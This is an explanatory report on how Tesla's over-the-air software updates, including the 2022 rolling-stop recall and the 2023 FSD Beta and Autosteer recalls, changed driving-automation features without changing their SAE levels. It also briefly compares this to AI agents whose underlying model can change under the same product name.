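# Over-the-air updates that change what an automation feature does after sale

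## Automation features, software updates and recalls

An automation feature is a named function of a car, such as Tesla's Autosteer, that performs part or all of the driving under stated conditions. Such a feature relies mostly on software, which carmakers can update wirelessly, without a workshop visit. These over-the-air (OTA) updates can change how a feature drives years after the car is sold. The feature usually keeps its name and the level of automation the maker has stated for it, but the car may take a junction differently or check more often that the driver is watching the road.

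### The levels of driving automation

The levels come from J3016, a voluntary standard first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, was in use when Tesla carried out two large recalls in 2023. It grades features from 0 to 5 by how the driving is divided between the feature and the person.

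At Level 0 the person does all the driving, even if the car sounds a warning or brakes in an emergency. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch the surroundings, supervise the feature and step in at once when something goes wrong. A Level 3 feature performs the entire driving task while it is on. The person does not have to supervise it but must be ready to take over on request, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. A Level 4 feature needs no one on standby because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 feature can do all this wherever a typically skilled person could drive.

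The most important division is between the levels up to Level 2, where the person is always the driver, and those from Level 3 upwards, where the feature drives while it is on. One of the drafters of the J3016 standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the committee wanted "a very bright line" there, and that there is no "Level 2-Plus". The industry adopted the term anyway. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) applies it to advanced systems, many of them hands-free, that leave the driver responsible. It attributes makers' preference for these systems to liability, because the manufacturer is responsible for the driving from Level 3 upwards. J3016 itself assigns only technical roles, not legal ones. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class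 and EQS. If makers keep adding abilities without moving to Level 3, the features classed as Level 2 will have less and less in common.

Under J3016, a level of automation applies to a feature rather than to the whole car. One car can have several features at different levels, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The manufacturer determines each feature's level, and outsiders can't work it out from test drives alone, because it depends on the role that the design and instructions assign to the person, regardless of what the person does. For example, someone who stares at a phone while adaptive cruise control holds the speed is still the driver under J3016.

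The level also omits the conditions in which a feature works. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds. SAE International therefore asks that any accurate description of a feature below Level 5 also include its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed it. Level 3 and Level 4 features must monitor those limits and prevent their own operation outside them. The standard does not require this at Level 2, where a maker may leave the driver to judge whether the road is suitable.

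Most people who use the levels of driving automation have never read their definitions in the SAE standard, J3016. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the standard. They found that the public learns about the levels through the media and considers them when choosing a car, but that the audience's understanding does not match the standard well. The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), still applies each level to the feature that is on, but rewords the short descriptions to make them clearer. It now describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary".

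Tesla's features show how much Level 2 features can differ. Basic Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed and the distance to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which adds steering. Drivers call it Autopilot when both are on. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists both as Level 2, though cruise control on its own fits J3016's example of Level 1. Tesla designed Autosteer, as a standalone feature, for controlled-access highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a separate feature that also works on city streets, where it handles traffic lights, pedestrians and parking. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described the test version, FSD Beta, as a Level 2 driver support feature, although the name suggests Level 5. The versions that owners drive today still require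 supervision.

### One update, from release to installation

In the summer of 2026 Tesla sent a version of FSD called v14 Lite to older cars with the Hardware 3 computer, which lacks the memory and bandwidth to run the full v14 software of newer Hardware 4 cars. Hardware 3 cars had stayed on version 12.6 since early 2025 while the newer ones received later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*. Tesla closed part of the gap by distillation, which means training a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Early descriptions put the small network at about 15 per cent of the larger one's size, as Teslarati's *Tesla's two defunct flagship models are getting a big upgrade* (2026) reported.

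Tesla released the update in stages. The first build, 2026.20.5.1, reached early-access customers in late June, and Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the company would expand the group over the following weeks depending on their feedback. A second build, 2026.20.6.10, followed in mid-July and went to most other Hardware 3 cars in the United States and Canada. It also let drivers start a trip from Park without pressing the brake pedal to confirm. Tesla then released the update in South Korea. Owners of Hardware 3 Model S and Model X cars were still waiting on 7 September, apparently because Tesla had to validate the software separately for those models. Elsewhere, the release date depended on regional testing and regulatory approval.

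For some weeks, three generations of FSD were in use at the same time: 12.6 on older cars still waiting for the update, v14 Lite on those that had received it, and full v14 on Hardware 4. All three had the same name and required supervision. Teslarati reported that some drivers who moved from 12.6 to v14 Lite noticed large improvements, while others described new indecision or braking for no visible reason. These anecdotes can't establish how often either occurred, but they concern the part of the feature's behaviour that an automation level does not describe.

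Tesla decides how, when and where to send each update and does not send updates on request, according to the *Software Updates* chapter of its owner's manual. Owners can choose between two update settings, Standard and Advanced. In a support article also titled *Software Updates*, Tesla promises owners who choose Advanced each update as soon as it is available for their configuration and region, though the setting does not make them early-access customers. The car downloads the software automatically, normally over Wi-Fi, and can be driven during the download. A clock icon then appears on the touchscreen, which the owner taps to install the update immediately or schedule it. The car must stay in Park and cannot be driven during installation, which takes about half an hour for some updates and longer for others. Afterwards, the touchscreen displays release notes, which Tesla urges owners to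 read because they may contain safety information or new operating instructions.

Owners can postpone an update, but they cannot choose which parts to install or return to the earlier version afterwards. If they postpone it, the installation screen stays until they install the update, the warranty does not cover harm that results from not updating, and some features may stop working.

The documents also do not always keep up with the software. In the manual's *Feature Availability Statement*, Tesla warns that a car "may not operate exactly as described", depending on the software it runs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026), citing a single post on X, reported that a new build released in October 2026 had the same release notes as the previous one. The site interpreted the update as a round of bug fixes, which may be right, but a driver could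 not confirm this from the notes.

### Classification, approval and recall

Classification, certification and recall are separate acts by different parties and carry different legal weight, though news reports tend to conflate them. Classification is the maker's statement that a feature is, for example, Level 2. No authority has to agree, and SAE International describes J3016 as a taxonomy and states explicitly that it is not a safety standard. Certification or approval is a legal act required before the vehicle can be sold. A recall follows when the maker or the regulator concludes that vehicles already on the road have a safety defect or fail to meet a legal standard.

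The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and may then sell it without a permit from NHTSA. The agency acts afterwards, through tests, investigations and recalls. The declaration covers only matters for which a standard exists, such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that NHTSA was still at the planning stage for automated vehicles in July 2026, when it announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the country's first performance standards for them. A buyer therefore learns very little from a Tesla's US certification about how well Autosteer holds a lane, even on the day of sale, before any update. US law also never formally prohibited hands-free driving, so a maker can introduce it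 without first asking for permission.

Europe and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must examine and approve a vehicle type or system before the maker may sell it. Much of the technical content comes from regulations that governments agree through the UNECE, a United Nations body. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. It permits hands-free motorway driving and lane changes that the system starts by itself, provided that the system constantly monitors the driver. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, now at up to 130 km/h. A UN regulation alone does not make a system legal to use on the road, and S&P Global counts only a few countries, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, that have taken the Level 3 rules into national law. Type approval provides more information than US self-certification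 because someone other than the maker has checked the system against written requirements. However, that check applies to the system as it was at the time, and a separate UN regulation covers software updates to approved vehicles.

In US law, a recall requires the maker to report the safety defect to NHTSA, notify the owners and remedy the defect free of charge. These duties apply even if no car has to go to a dealer. The remedy is whatever change the maker declares will correct the defect, and for an automation feature that can be a software version. In its 2023 letter about FSD Beta, Tesla asked owners to check the version number on the touchscreen. Owners who already had the stated version or a later one could disregard the notice, and the rest were to accept the pending update as they would any other.

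A recall remedy and an ordinary update such as v14 Lite can look the same on the touchscreen, but in a recall the maker also files a public report with NHTSA. In it, the maker explains which vehicles it considers defective, what the defect is, how it could lead to a crash, what the remedy will do and when owners will be notified. Owners also learn that they may complain to NHTSA if the maker does not remedy the defect for free and within a reasonable time. If the agency doubts that the remedy works, or that the recall covers enough vehicles, it can open an investigation called a recall query. An ordinary update triggers none of this, even if it changes the driving far more than a recall remedy does.

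### The same arrangement in AI agents

AI agents now raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a file editor or a browser. The provider can replace this underlying model without changing the product's name. The permission mode is the setting that determines which actions the agent may take without asking the user. For example, a programmer might let an agent edit files freely but require it to ask before deleting anything. Users and companies can often choose to refer to the model by a fixed version, which always means the same model, or by an alias, which the provider can point to a newer model whenever it chooses. A programmer who uses an alias may therefore find that a different model is editing the files under the same product name and permissions.

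People decide how closely to watch a system, whether a car or an agent, partly from labels assigned earlier. An automation level defines who is supposed to be driving, and an approval records that a system met certain requirements on a certain date. If the software has since changed, how far do the earlier classification and approval still apply?

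## Tesla's two recalls of 2023

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because of how FSD Beta drove at junctions and responded to speed limits. In December it recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autosteer's driver checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla remedied both defects with over-the-air updates. Both times it acted after pressure from NHTSA, though it disputed the agency's analysis. A smaller recall in 2022 had already shown that a behaviour Tesla built on purpose could count as a safety defect.

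### The rolling-stop recall of 2022

On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent software version 2020.40.4.10 to the limited group of owners testing FSD Beta. The update added a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass without halting through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The driver had to have enabled the function in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, at less than 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility. It had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

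Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it in 53,822 cars, starting with software version 2021.44.30.15. The company knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims connected with the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). In its filing, however, Tesla accepted that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The software worked as its designers intended, so the defect was in the design rather than in a broken or worn part.

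Tesla never installed the function that let cars roll through stop signs on new cars at the factory. It added the function in one update and removed it in another about fifteen months later, and FSD Beta kept the same name throughout. Tesla had to file a defect report with NHTSA when it decided to remove the function, but not when it added it.

### February 2023: how FSD Beta drove

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla that it had potential concerns about FSD Beta in four road situations and asked the company to file a recall notice. After numerous meetings with the agency, Tesla decided on 7 February to conduct a voluntary recall. It wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that it did so "out of an abundance of caution" and "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Krisher (2023) reported in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* that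 NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests, which were part of a wider investigation of Tesla's automation features that stayed open after the recall.

The recall covered Model S, X, 3 and Y cars that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it. It applied to every version of the feature before the one with the remedy. Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of the cars had the defect. As with the rolling stop, they had all acquired the defect after production, because Tesla did not install FSD Beta during manufacture.

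Tesla and NHTSA described the faults differently. Tesla wrote that in "certain rare circumstances" the feature could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. NHTSA's *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), the letter acknowledging the recall, says that the system may allow the car to "act unsafe around intersections".

| Situation | Tesla's description | NHTSA's description | Change in the remedy |
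|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-only lanes | Changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight | Going straight through a junction while in a turn-only lane | The car treats the manoeuvre as a lane change and indicates |
| Stop signs | The "perceived duration" of the car's halt at certain junctions, particularly clear ones | Entering the junction without coming to a complete stop | The car slows down in a different way |
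| Yellow lights | Driving or turning through certain junctions on a "stale" yellow light | Entering the junction on a steady yellow without due caution | The car weighs stopping against continuing by a new method |
| Speed limits | Adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones, given the signs detected and the driver's setting | Responding too little to new limits, or not adequately accounting for a driver's setting above the limit | Drivers can no longer set a fixed margin above the limit |

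Tesla's and NHTSA's accounts differ most over stop signs. Tesla's wording suggests that the car stops, though perhaps too briefly in an onlooker's view, while NHTSA said the car might not stop at all.

In its filing, Tesla said little about the remedy beyond promising that the update would improve how FSD Beta "negotiates certain driving maneuvers". NHTSA required Tesla to amend the filing to describe its programme for remedying the defect. The text shown on owners' touchscreens gave more detail. According to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the software now considered how hard the car would have to brake for a yellow light, how long it would take to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red.

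The rest of the text, which Tessie's *Version 2022.45.15* reproduces, covers speed and turn lanes. Drivers had been able to set FSD Beta to exceed the detected speed limit by either a fixed amount or a percentage, and Tesla removed the fixed-amount option. The difference matters most on slow roads. Where the limit is 25 mph, a 10 mph margin allows 35 mph, while a 10 per cent margin allows 27.5 mph. The car might still go straight on from a turn lane, but it would now use its indicator to warn other drivers.

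Tesla had identified 18 warranty claims, received between May 2019 and September 2022, that might relate to the four situations, and it knew of no injuries or deaths. These figures are poor measures of how often the faults occurred, because a driver whose car hurries through a yellow light has nothing to repair, and one who brakes in time may not report anything. NHTSA's tests were better suited to finding such behaviour, but they could not show how common it was across several hundred thousand owners' cars.

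Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that he doubted software alone could fix all the problems in a system that relied on cameras. He also questioned whether NHTSA would require tests before the recall update was released. The agency replied that it works closely with makers on their remedies "to ensure adequacy". Musk objected to calling an over-the-air update a recall.

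Tesla stopped supplying FSD Beta to new buyers and subscribers until it had a corrected version, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 11.3.1 to employees to address OTA recall [2022.45.10]*. NHTSA had reminded the company that US law forbids a manufacturer from selling a vehicle with a defect it has reported until it fixes that defect. Tesla began sending out the fix, FSD Beta 11.3.1, on 6 March 2023, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. Employees received it first, and at least some ordinary testers had it by 8 March, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Beta 11.3.1 for Regular Testers [Release Notes]* (2023).

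Owners of cars with an NVIDIA Tegra, an older processor, had to wait for a fix. In an interim letter, Tesla told them that the remedy was "not yet available" and that they did not need to do anything for now. It did not tell them to stop using FSD Beta.

According to the release notes on Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla software, the update also extended FSD Beta to highways, where it replaced driving software more than four years old. This change, the first item in the notes, was much larger than the four corrections, but Tesla had not listed it as part of the remedy in its recall filing. Owners cannot install only part of an update, so anyone who wanted the corrections for stop signs and yellow lights had to accept the new highway software too. A before-and-after comparison of these cars would therefore measure both changes together.

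### December 2023: how Autosteer supervised the driver

The second recall followed an investigation into collisions with emergency vehicles. On 13 August 2021 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of eleven incidents involving stationary first-responder vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22-002), a deeper stage of investigation. Tesla answered extensive requests for information over the following year.

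NHTSA and Tesla met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023 to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions, its expectation of a voluntary recall and the software changes that Tesla proposed in response. On 5 December Tesla decided to recall the cars. It told NHTSA that it did so "in the interest of resolving EA22-002" and, as in February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla filed the recall report on 12 December, almost 28 months after the investigation began. The February recall had taken three weeks from NHTSA's request to Tesla's filing.

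The December recall covered Model S, X, 3 and Y cars with Autosteer that Tesla had built up to 7 December 2023, including some Model S cars from as early as October 2012. Tesla said the defect was that, in certain circumstances, "the prominence and scope of the feature's controls may not be sufficient" to prevent misuse by the driver. These controls are the alerts, checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver attentive. Tesla said drivers might misuse Autosteer by not staying ready to intervene, not noticing that it was off, or not recognising that they were using it where it worked less well. It had found nine warranty claims that might relate to the defect.

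NHTSA put more of the responsibility on the design. Its *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, called the misuse foreseeable. It concluded that the checks on the driver were too weak for a feature that allowed so much, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA also stated that its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion in the recall report, even though Tesla had recorded its disagreement there. Both agreed that the controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances, but Tesla did not specify in the report which parts of the agency's analysis it rejected.

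### The crashes NHTSA examined

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or shortly before. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the review's two stages. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders, data logs and other information in depth. For another 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, they started from reports Tesla had submitted under a standing NHTSA order on crashes involving automation features. For this second group, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some crashes.

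The agency set 489 crashes aside and kept 467, which fell into three groups.

| NHTSA's finding | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Kept** | | | | |
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | – |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer inadvertently | 55 | 56 | 111 | – |
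| **Set aside** | | | | |
| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta crash | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Other | – | 37 | 37 | – |
| **All crashes reviewed** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

All 14 deaths in the retained crashes occurred in frontal collisions. NHTSA counted 54 injuries across the 467 crashes, 49 of them in frontal collisions. The true number of injuries is probably higher, because the agency's detailed table has injury figures only for the 446 crashes it studied in depth.

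NHTSA tried to establish whether an attentive driver could have reacted before impact in the frontal collisions. In 109 of the 143 cases from the in-depth stage, it had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible. This was at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and under two seconds in only 8. The agency also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 per cent of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent.

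One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the tractor-trailer in time to avoid it. Four months earlier, in North Carolina, a Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. Investigators found that both the bus and the child would have been visible.

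According to NHTSA, these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". This is the strongest evidence of a defect in the feature rather than mere carelessness by its users, because the system had classed these drivers as attentive and they then failed to react to a hazard in plain view.

In the 111 crashes that followed an inadvertent cancellation, the driver had turned the wheel firmly enough to switch off Autosteer, but cruise control stayed on. The car held its speed without steering, and a driver who had not noticed could let it drift off the road. Of the 55 such crashes in the in-depth stage, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. In the 145 low-grip crashes, typically on wet roads, the car lost traction and left its lane almost at once. NHTSA noted that Tesla recommended against using the system in such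 conditions, though the company did not prevent drivers from doing so.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. The others it tested let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane centring automatically, while Autosteer resisted the adjustment and then switched off. The agency thought this design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with permissive operation, and it criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

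The method has limits, some of which NHTSA acknowledged. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla does not learn of every crash. A car can send data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla largely receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Other makers mostly depend on customers to report crashes, so simply comparing crash totals between makers would also be misleading.

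NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened rather than how often. This evidence can show that Autosteer's checks let inattentive drivers continue, but not whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because NHTSA did not compare the number of crashes with the miles driven in each condition. Crash records also leave out cases where a warning worked and no crash occurred.

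NHTSA listed the 75 FSD Beta crashes but did not include them in any of the three groups. Its findings therefore concern Autopilot and do not necessarily apply to FSD Beta.

### The controls that Tesla added

The remedy added or tightened five controls but did not disable Autosteer or restrict it to the controlled-access highways for which Tesla had designed it. NHTSA listed the controls in a later letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

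The most visible change was to the alerts that tell drivers to pay attention. Tesla enlarged the text and moved it higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's line of sight, but only in the Model 3 and Model Y.

Tesla addressed the inadvertent cancellations by making Autosteer simpler to start. Drivers previously pulled the stalk twice to start it, and if they steered against it, they could be left with cruise control alone. With the single-pull option, one pull starts both functions and any override ends both. The car then slows more noticeably, which alerts the driver that it is no longer steering. On cars already on the road, the option was off until the owner selected it in a menu. Tesla had offered the option as an ordinary convenience before making it part of the remedy for a safety defect. Tessie's *Version 2023.44.1* (2023) shows it in a release of 22 November, almost three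 weeks before Tesla filed the recall report.

Tesla also made the attentiveness requirements stricter when a car using Autosteer off the highway approaches traffic lights or stop signs, and increased monitoring just after the driver switches the system on. People use Autosteer on roads for which Tesla did not intend it. The stricter requirements near junctions address this problem by demanding more of the driver, but they leave the feature available.

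The last control was suspension, the only one whose effect carries over from one drive to the next. If a driver ignores several visual and audible warnings, the car switches Autopilot off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a forced disengagement. After three or five of these, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver loses access to Autopilot for about a week. Disengagements that the driver initiates do not count.

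Owners learned of these changes from on-screen release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.2* (2023) reproduces. The recall appears there after Apple Podcasts, new arcade games, a light show and custom lock sounds. Its entry lists the larger alerts, the single pull, the stricter requirements near junctions and the suspension, but omits the fifth change, increased monitoring after engagement.

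### How many cars received the remedy

Tesla began putting the new software on cars in production on 7 December 2023 and planned to start sending it to existing cars on or shortly after 12 December. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, cars with a cabin camera and Hardware 3 or 4 came first. Those with older computers, or with Hardware 3 but no camera, were to follow. Tesla scheduled the letters to owners for 10 February 2024, so a car's software could change two months before its owner was sent an explanation.

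Tesla reported 1,821,966 remedied cars, or 89.7 per cent of the total, in the first of eight quarterly reports, submitted in May 2024. The number rose to 1,982,431, or 97.6 per cent, by October that year. By the last report, in January 2026, it was 2,007,492, or 98.8 per cent, with only 1,858 cars added in the final quarter, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Two years after the recall of two million vehicles, 23,728 still lacked the remedy. Some may no longer be on the road, although Tesla reported none as scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe of so many vehicles, including models more than ten years old. *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, on the website Vehicle Safety Recalls, gives a completion rate of 96.5 per cent for the February recall.

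These figures measure how many cars Tesla counted as remedied, but not how many owners turned on the single-pull option or whether drivers became more attentive. NHTSA had doubts about the remedy and opened a recall query on the day it closed EA22-002.

The remedy for the February 2023 recall changed how FSD Beta drives: when it stops for a yellow light, how it slows for a stop sign, and whether it signals when leaving a turn lane. The December remedy changed how the car supervises a driver using Autosteer, with bigger warnings, stricter checks and a penalty for ignoring them. Tesla classed both features as Level 2, and the updates did not change that.

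## Which updates change a feature's automation level

An update can change how well a feature drives, where it may operate, how the car monitors the driver and who must watch the road. Under J3016, a feature moves between Levels 2, 3 and 4 only when the division of the driving task between the person and the feature changes. Tesla's 2023 remedies left FSD Beta and Autosteer at Level 2 because the driver still had to watch the road. Operating conditions affect the level only in distinguishing Level 4 from Level 5.

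### What an update would have to change

The current edition of J3016 dates from September 2026. Its new short descriptions of the levels, which SAE International cautions are not the definitions, place the boundaries where the 2021 edition did. Tesla released all the updates discussed below while the 2021 edition was current, so that edition's detailed rules apply to them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July as part of an investigation of FSD in poor visibility, also uses the 2021 definitions.

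A Level 2 feature already steers and controls speed. For an update to raise it to Level 3, the feature would also have to detect and respond to everything on the road that affects the driving. It would have to detect when it was about to leave its operating conditions or when part of the system had failed, and alert the person to take over early enough for them to respond. The maker would also have to tell the person that they no longer needed to supervise, since the instructions are part of how SAE International defines the person's role.

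To reach Level 4, the feature would have to bring the car to a stable stop without help whenever it fails or reaches its limits. A feature that can pull over where there is a clear hard shoulder, but needs the person's help where there is none, stays at Level 3. An update from Level 4 to Level 5 would remove the limits on roads, weather and time of day. It would not change anyone's role, because a Level 4 feature already works without help from the people in the car.

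None of these steps measures how safely or smoothly a feature drives. SAE International states that the levels do not rank features by merit or technical sophistication. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather needs far more advanced technology. An update can therefore make a poor Level 2 feature excellent without changing its level.

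SAE International also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5. However, City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists "L2.9 smart driving" among the slogans Chinese makers used at launch events before the government issued mandatory standards.

An update can make a feature look more automated without raising its level. For example, some Level 2 cars brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising. This resembles a Level 4 feature's response to a failure, but the driver must still supervise, so an update that adds it does not raise the level. Better automatic emergency braking does not raise the level either, because J3016's levels do not cover systems that intervene only momentarily.

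Outsiders cannot determine a feature's level by testing it. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, from a research consortium whose work informed the standard, notes that correct classification requires the maker's description of proper use. Poor performance does not lower a feature's level, so a Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle is still Level 5.

The same reasoning applies to prototypes. A Level 4 feature under test remains Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it, because the level depends on the product the maker intends to build. This makes FSD Beta harder to classify than Tesla's filings suggest. Tesla declared it Level 2, which was correct if the company meant to build a supervised feature, and the product it now sells as FSD (Supervised) fits that level. But if Tesla meant the finished product to drive unsupervised, the beta arguably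 belonged at a higher level from the start, with owners acting as test drivers. J3016 gives outsiders no way to check a maker's intention.

### Changes to Tesla's features compared

The table sorts seven changes by what each one altered. A dash means that Tesla and NHTSA described no change of that kind.

| Change | How well it drives | Where it may operate | How the car supervises the driver | Who must watch the road | Level |
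|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD Beta recall remedy, 2023 | Junctions and speed limits | – | – | Driver | 2 |
| Highway extension in the same update | New highway software | Highways added | – | Driver | 2 |
| Autosteer recall remedy, 2023 | – | – | Larger alerts, stricter checks, suspension | Driver | 2 |
| "FSD Degraded" alert, 2024 | – | – | Red became yellow, chime removed | Driver | 2 |
| FSD Beta renamed FSD (Supervised) | – | – | – | Driver | 2 |
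| FSD v14.2.1, 2025 | – | – | Musk said it allowed texting in some traffic | Driver | 2 |
| Model Y run as a Robotaxi, 2026 | – | – | – | Automated driving system | 3 or higher |

The highway extension changed the most. It extended FSD Beta to highways and gave it new software for driving on them, but the driver's duty stayed the same. SAE International advises stating a feature's operating conditions along with its level. A description that did this would have shown the addition of highways but not the new software.

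The Autosteer remedy left Autosteer at Level 2 but changed the level the car drops to when a driver cancels it inadvertently by moving the wheel. Previously, if cruise control stayed on, the car dropped to Level 1. With the single-pull option, the same movement takes it straight to Level 0.

In 2024 Tesla changed the alert that tells drivers poor visibility is degrading FSD from red with an audible chime to yellow and silent. In its July letter NHTSA asked why Tesla made the change and whether the company had studied its effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene. The new alert might be an improvement if the old one sounded so often that drivers ignored it, but it might also be easier to miss. In either case, the feature's automation level does not reflect the change.

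The renaming did not change the feature's automation level. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the summary that opened an investigation of red-light running and wrong-way driving, covers versions under both names and records that Tesla classes FSD as Level 2. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver present, cars in which nobody is performing the driving task, and cars in which a system does any part of the driving. The new name is still more accurate, because "Supervised" rules out the first two meanings, while "Beta" meant only that the software was unfinished.

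### The texting update

In late 2025, a user of X who had been on the phone "for an extended period of time" asked whether FSD v14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He did not say which of the car's checks Tesla had relaxed, if any.

If Musk meant that the car now allows some phone use before warning the driver, the update changed how the car monitors the driver, and FSD is still Level 2. J3016 does not list monitoring the driver among the tasks of a Level 2 feature, so a maker could weaken or remove the monitoring without changing the level. If he meant that the driver may stop watching the road, he was describing a Level 3 feature.

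Tesla's formal position matches the first reading. Its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, and in July 2026 NHTSA still described FSD as a partial automation system, which is J3016's name for Level 2. The condition about traffic is also difficult to apply in practice, because a driver has to keep looking at the traffic to judge whether it permits texting. If the driver lets the car decide instead, the car is doing part of the task that Level 2 leaves to the person.

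The update could not make texting while driving legal. Bryant, a journalist at the electric-car site EVMagz, noted that it is against the law in nearly all US states. NHTSA holds that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for the driving, including obeying traffic laws, so a driver who texts because the car now allows it may be breaking the law. Even a move to Level 3 would not determine whether texting is legal, because the roles defined in J3016 are not legal roles.

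In its July letter, NHTSA listed fifteen public statements and advertisements about FSD, including Musk's reply. The list also included his remark that an update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention" and a video he shared of a driver who makes espresso on the road, leans the seat back out of reach of the wheel and suggests that he could take a nap. The agency asked Tesla whether each item was accurate and whether it implied a higher level of automation than the system has. It also asked for a list of every activity Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on.

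These questions expose a weakness in how J3016 assigns levels. The standard lists the owner's manual as one of several ways to explain proper use, but it does not settle which message determines the level when the maker's messages conflict. Tesla's website advertises that FSD "Drives for You" and puts the requirement to supervise in a footnote in smaller print. FSD is plainly Level 2 if only the formal instructions count, but if the chief executive's advice also counts, Tesla has given its customers two incompatible roles.

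### One car model at two levels

A customer's Model Y and a Model Y in Tesla's taxi service can look alike but have different automation levels. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition about an estimated 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis (2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles). The petitioner alleges that they break the speed limit in active school zones with the automated driving system on, and supplied links to three videos. The agency recorded no crashes and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

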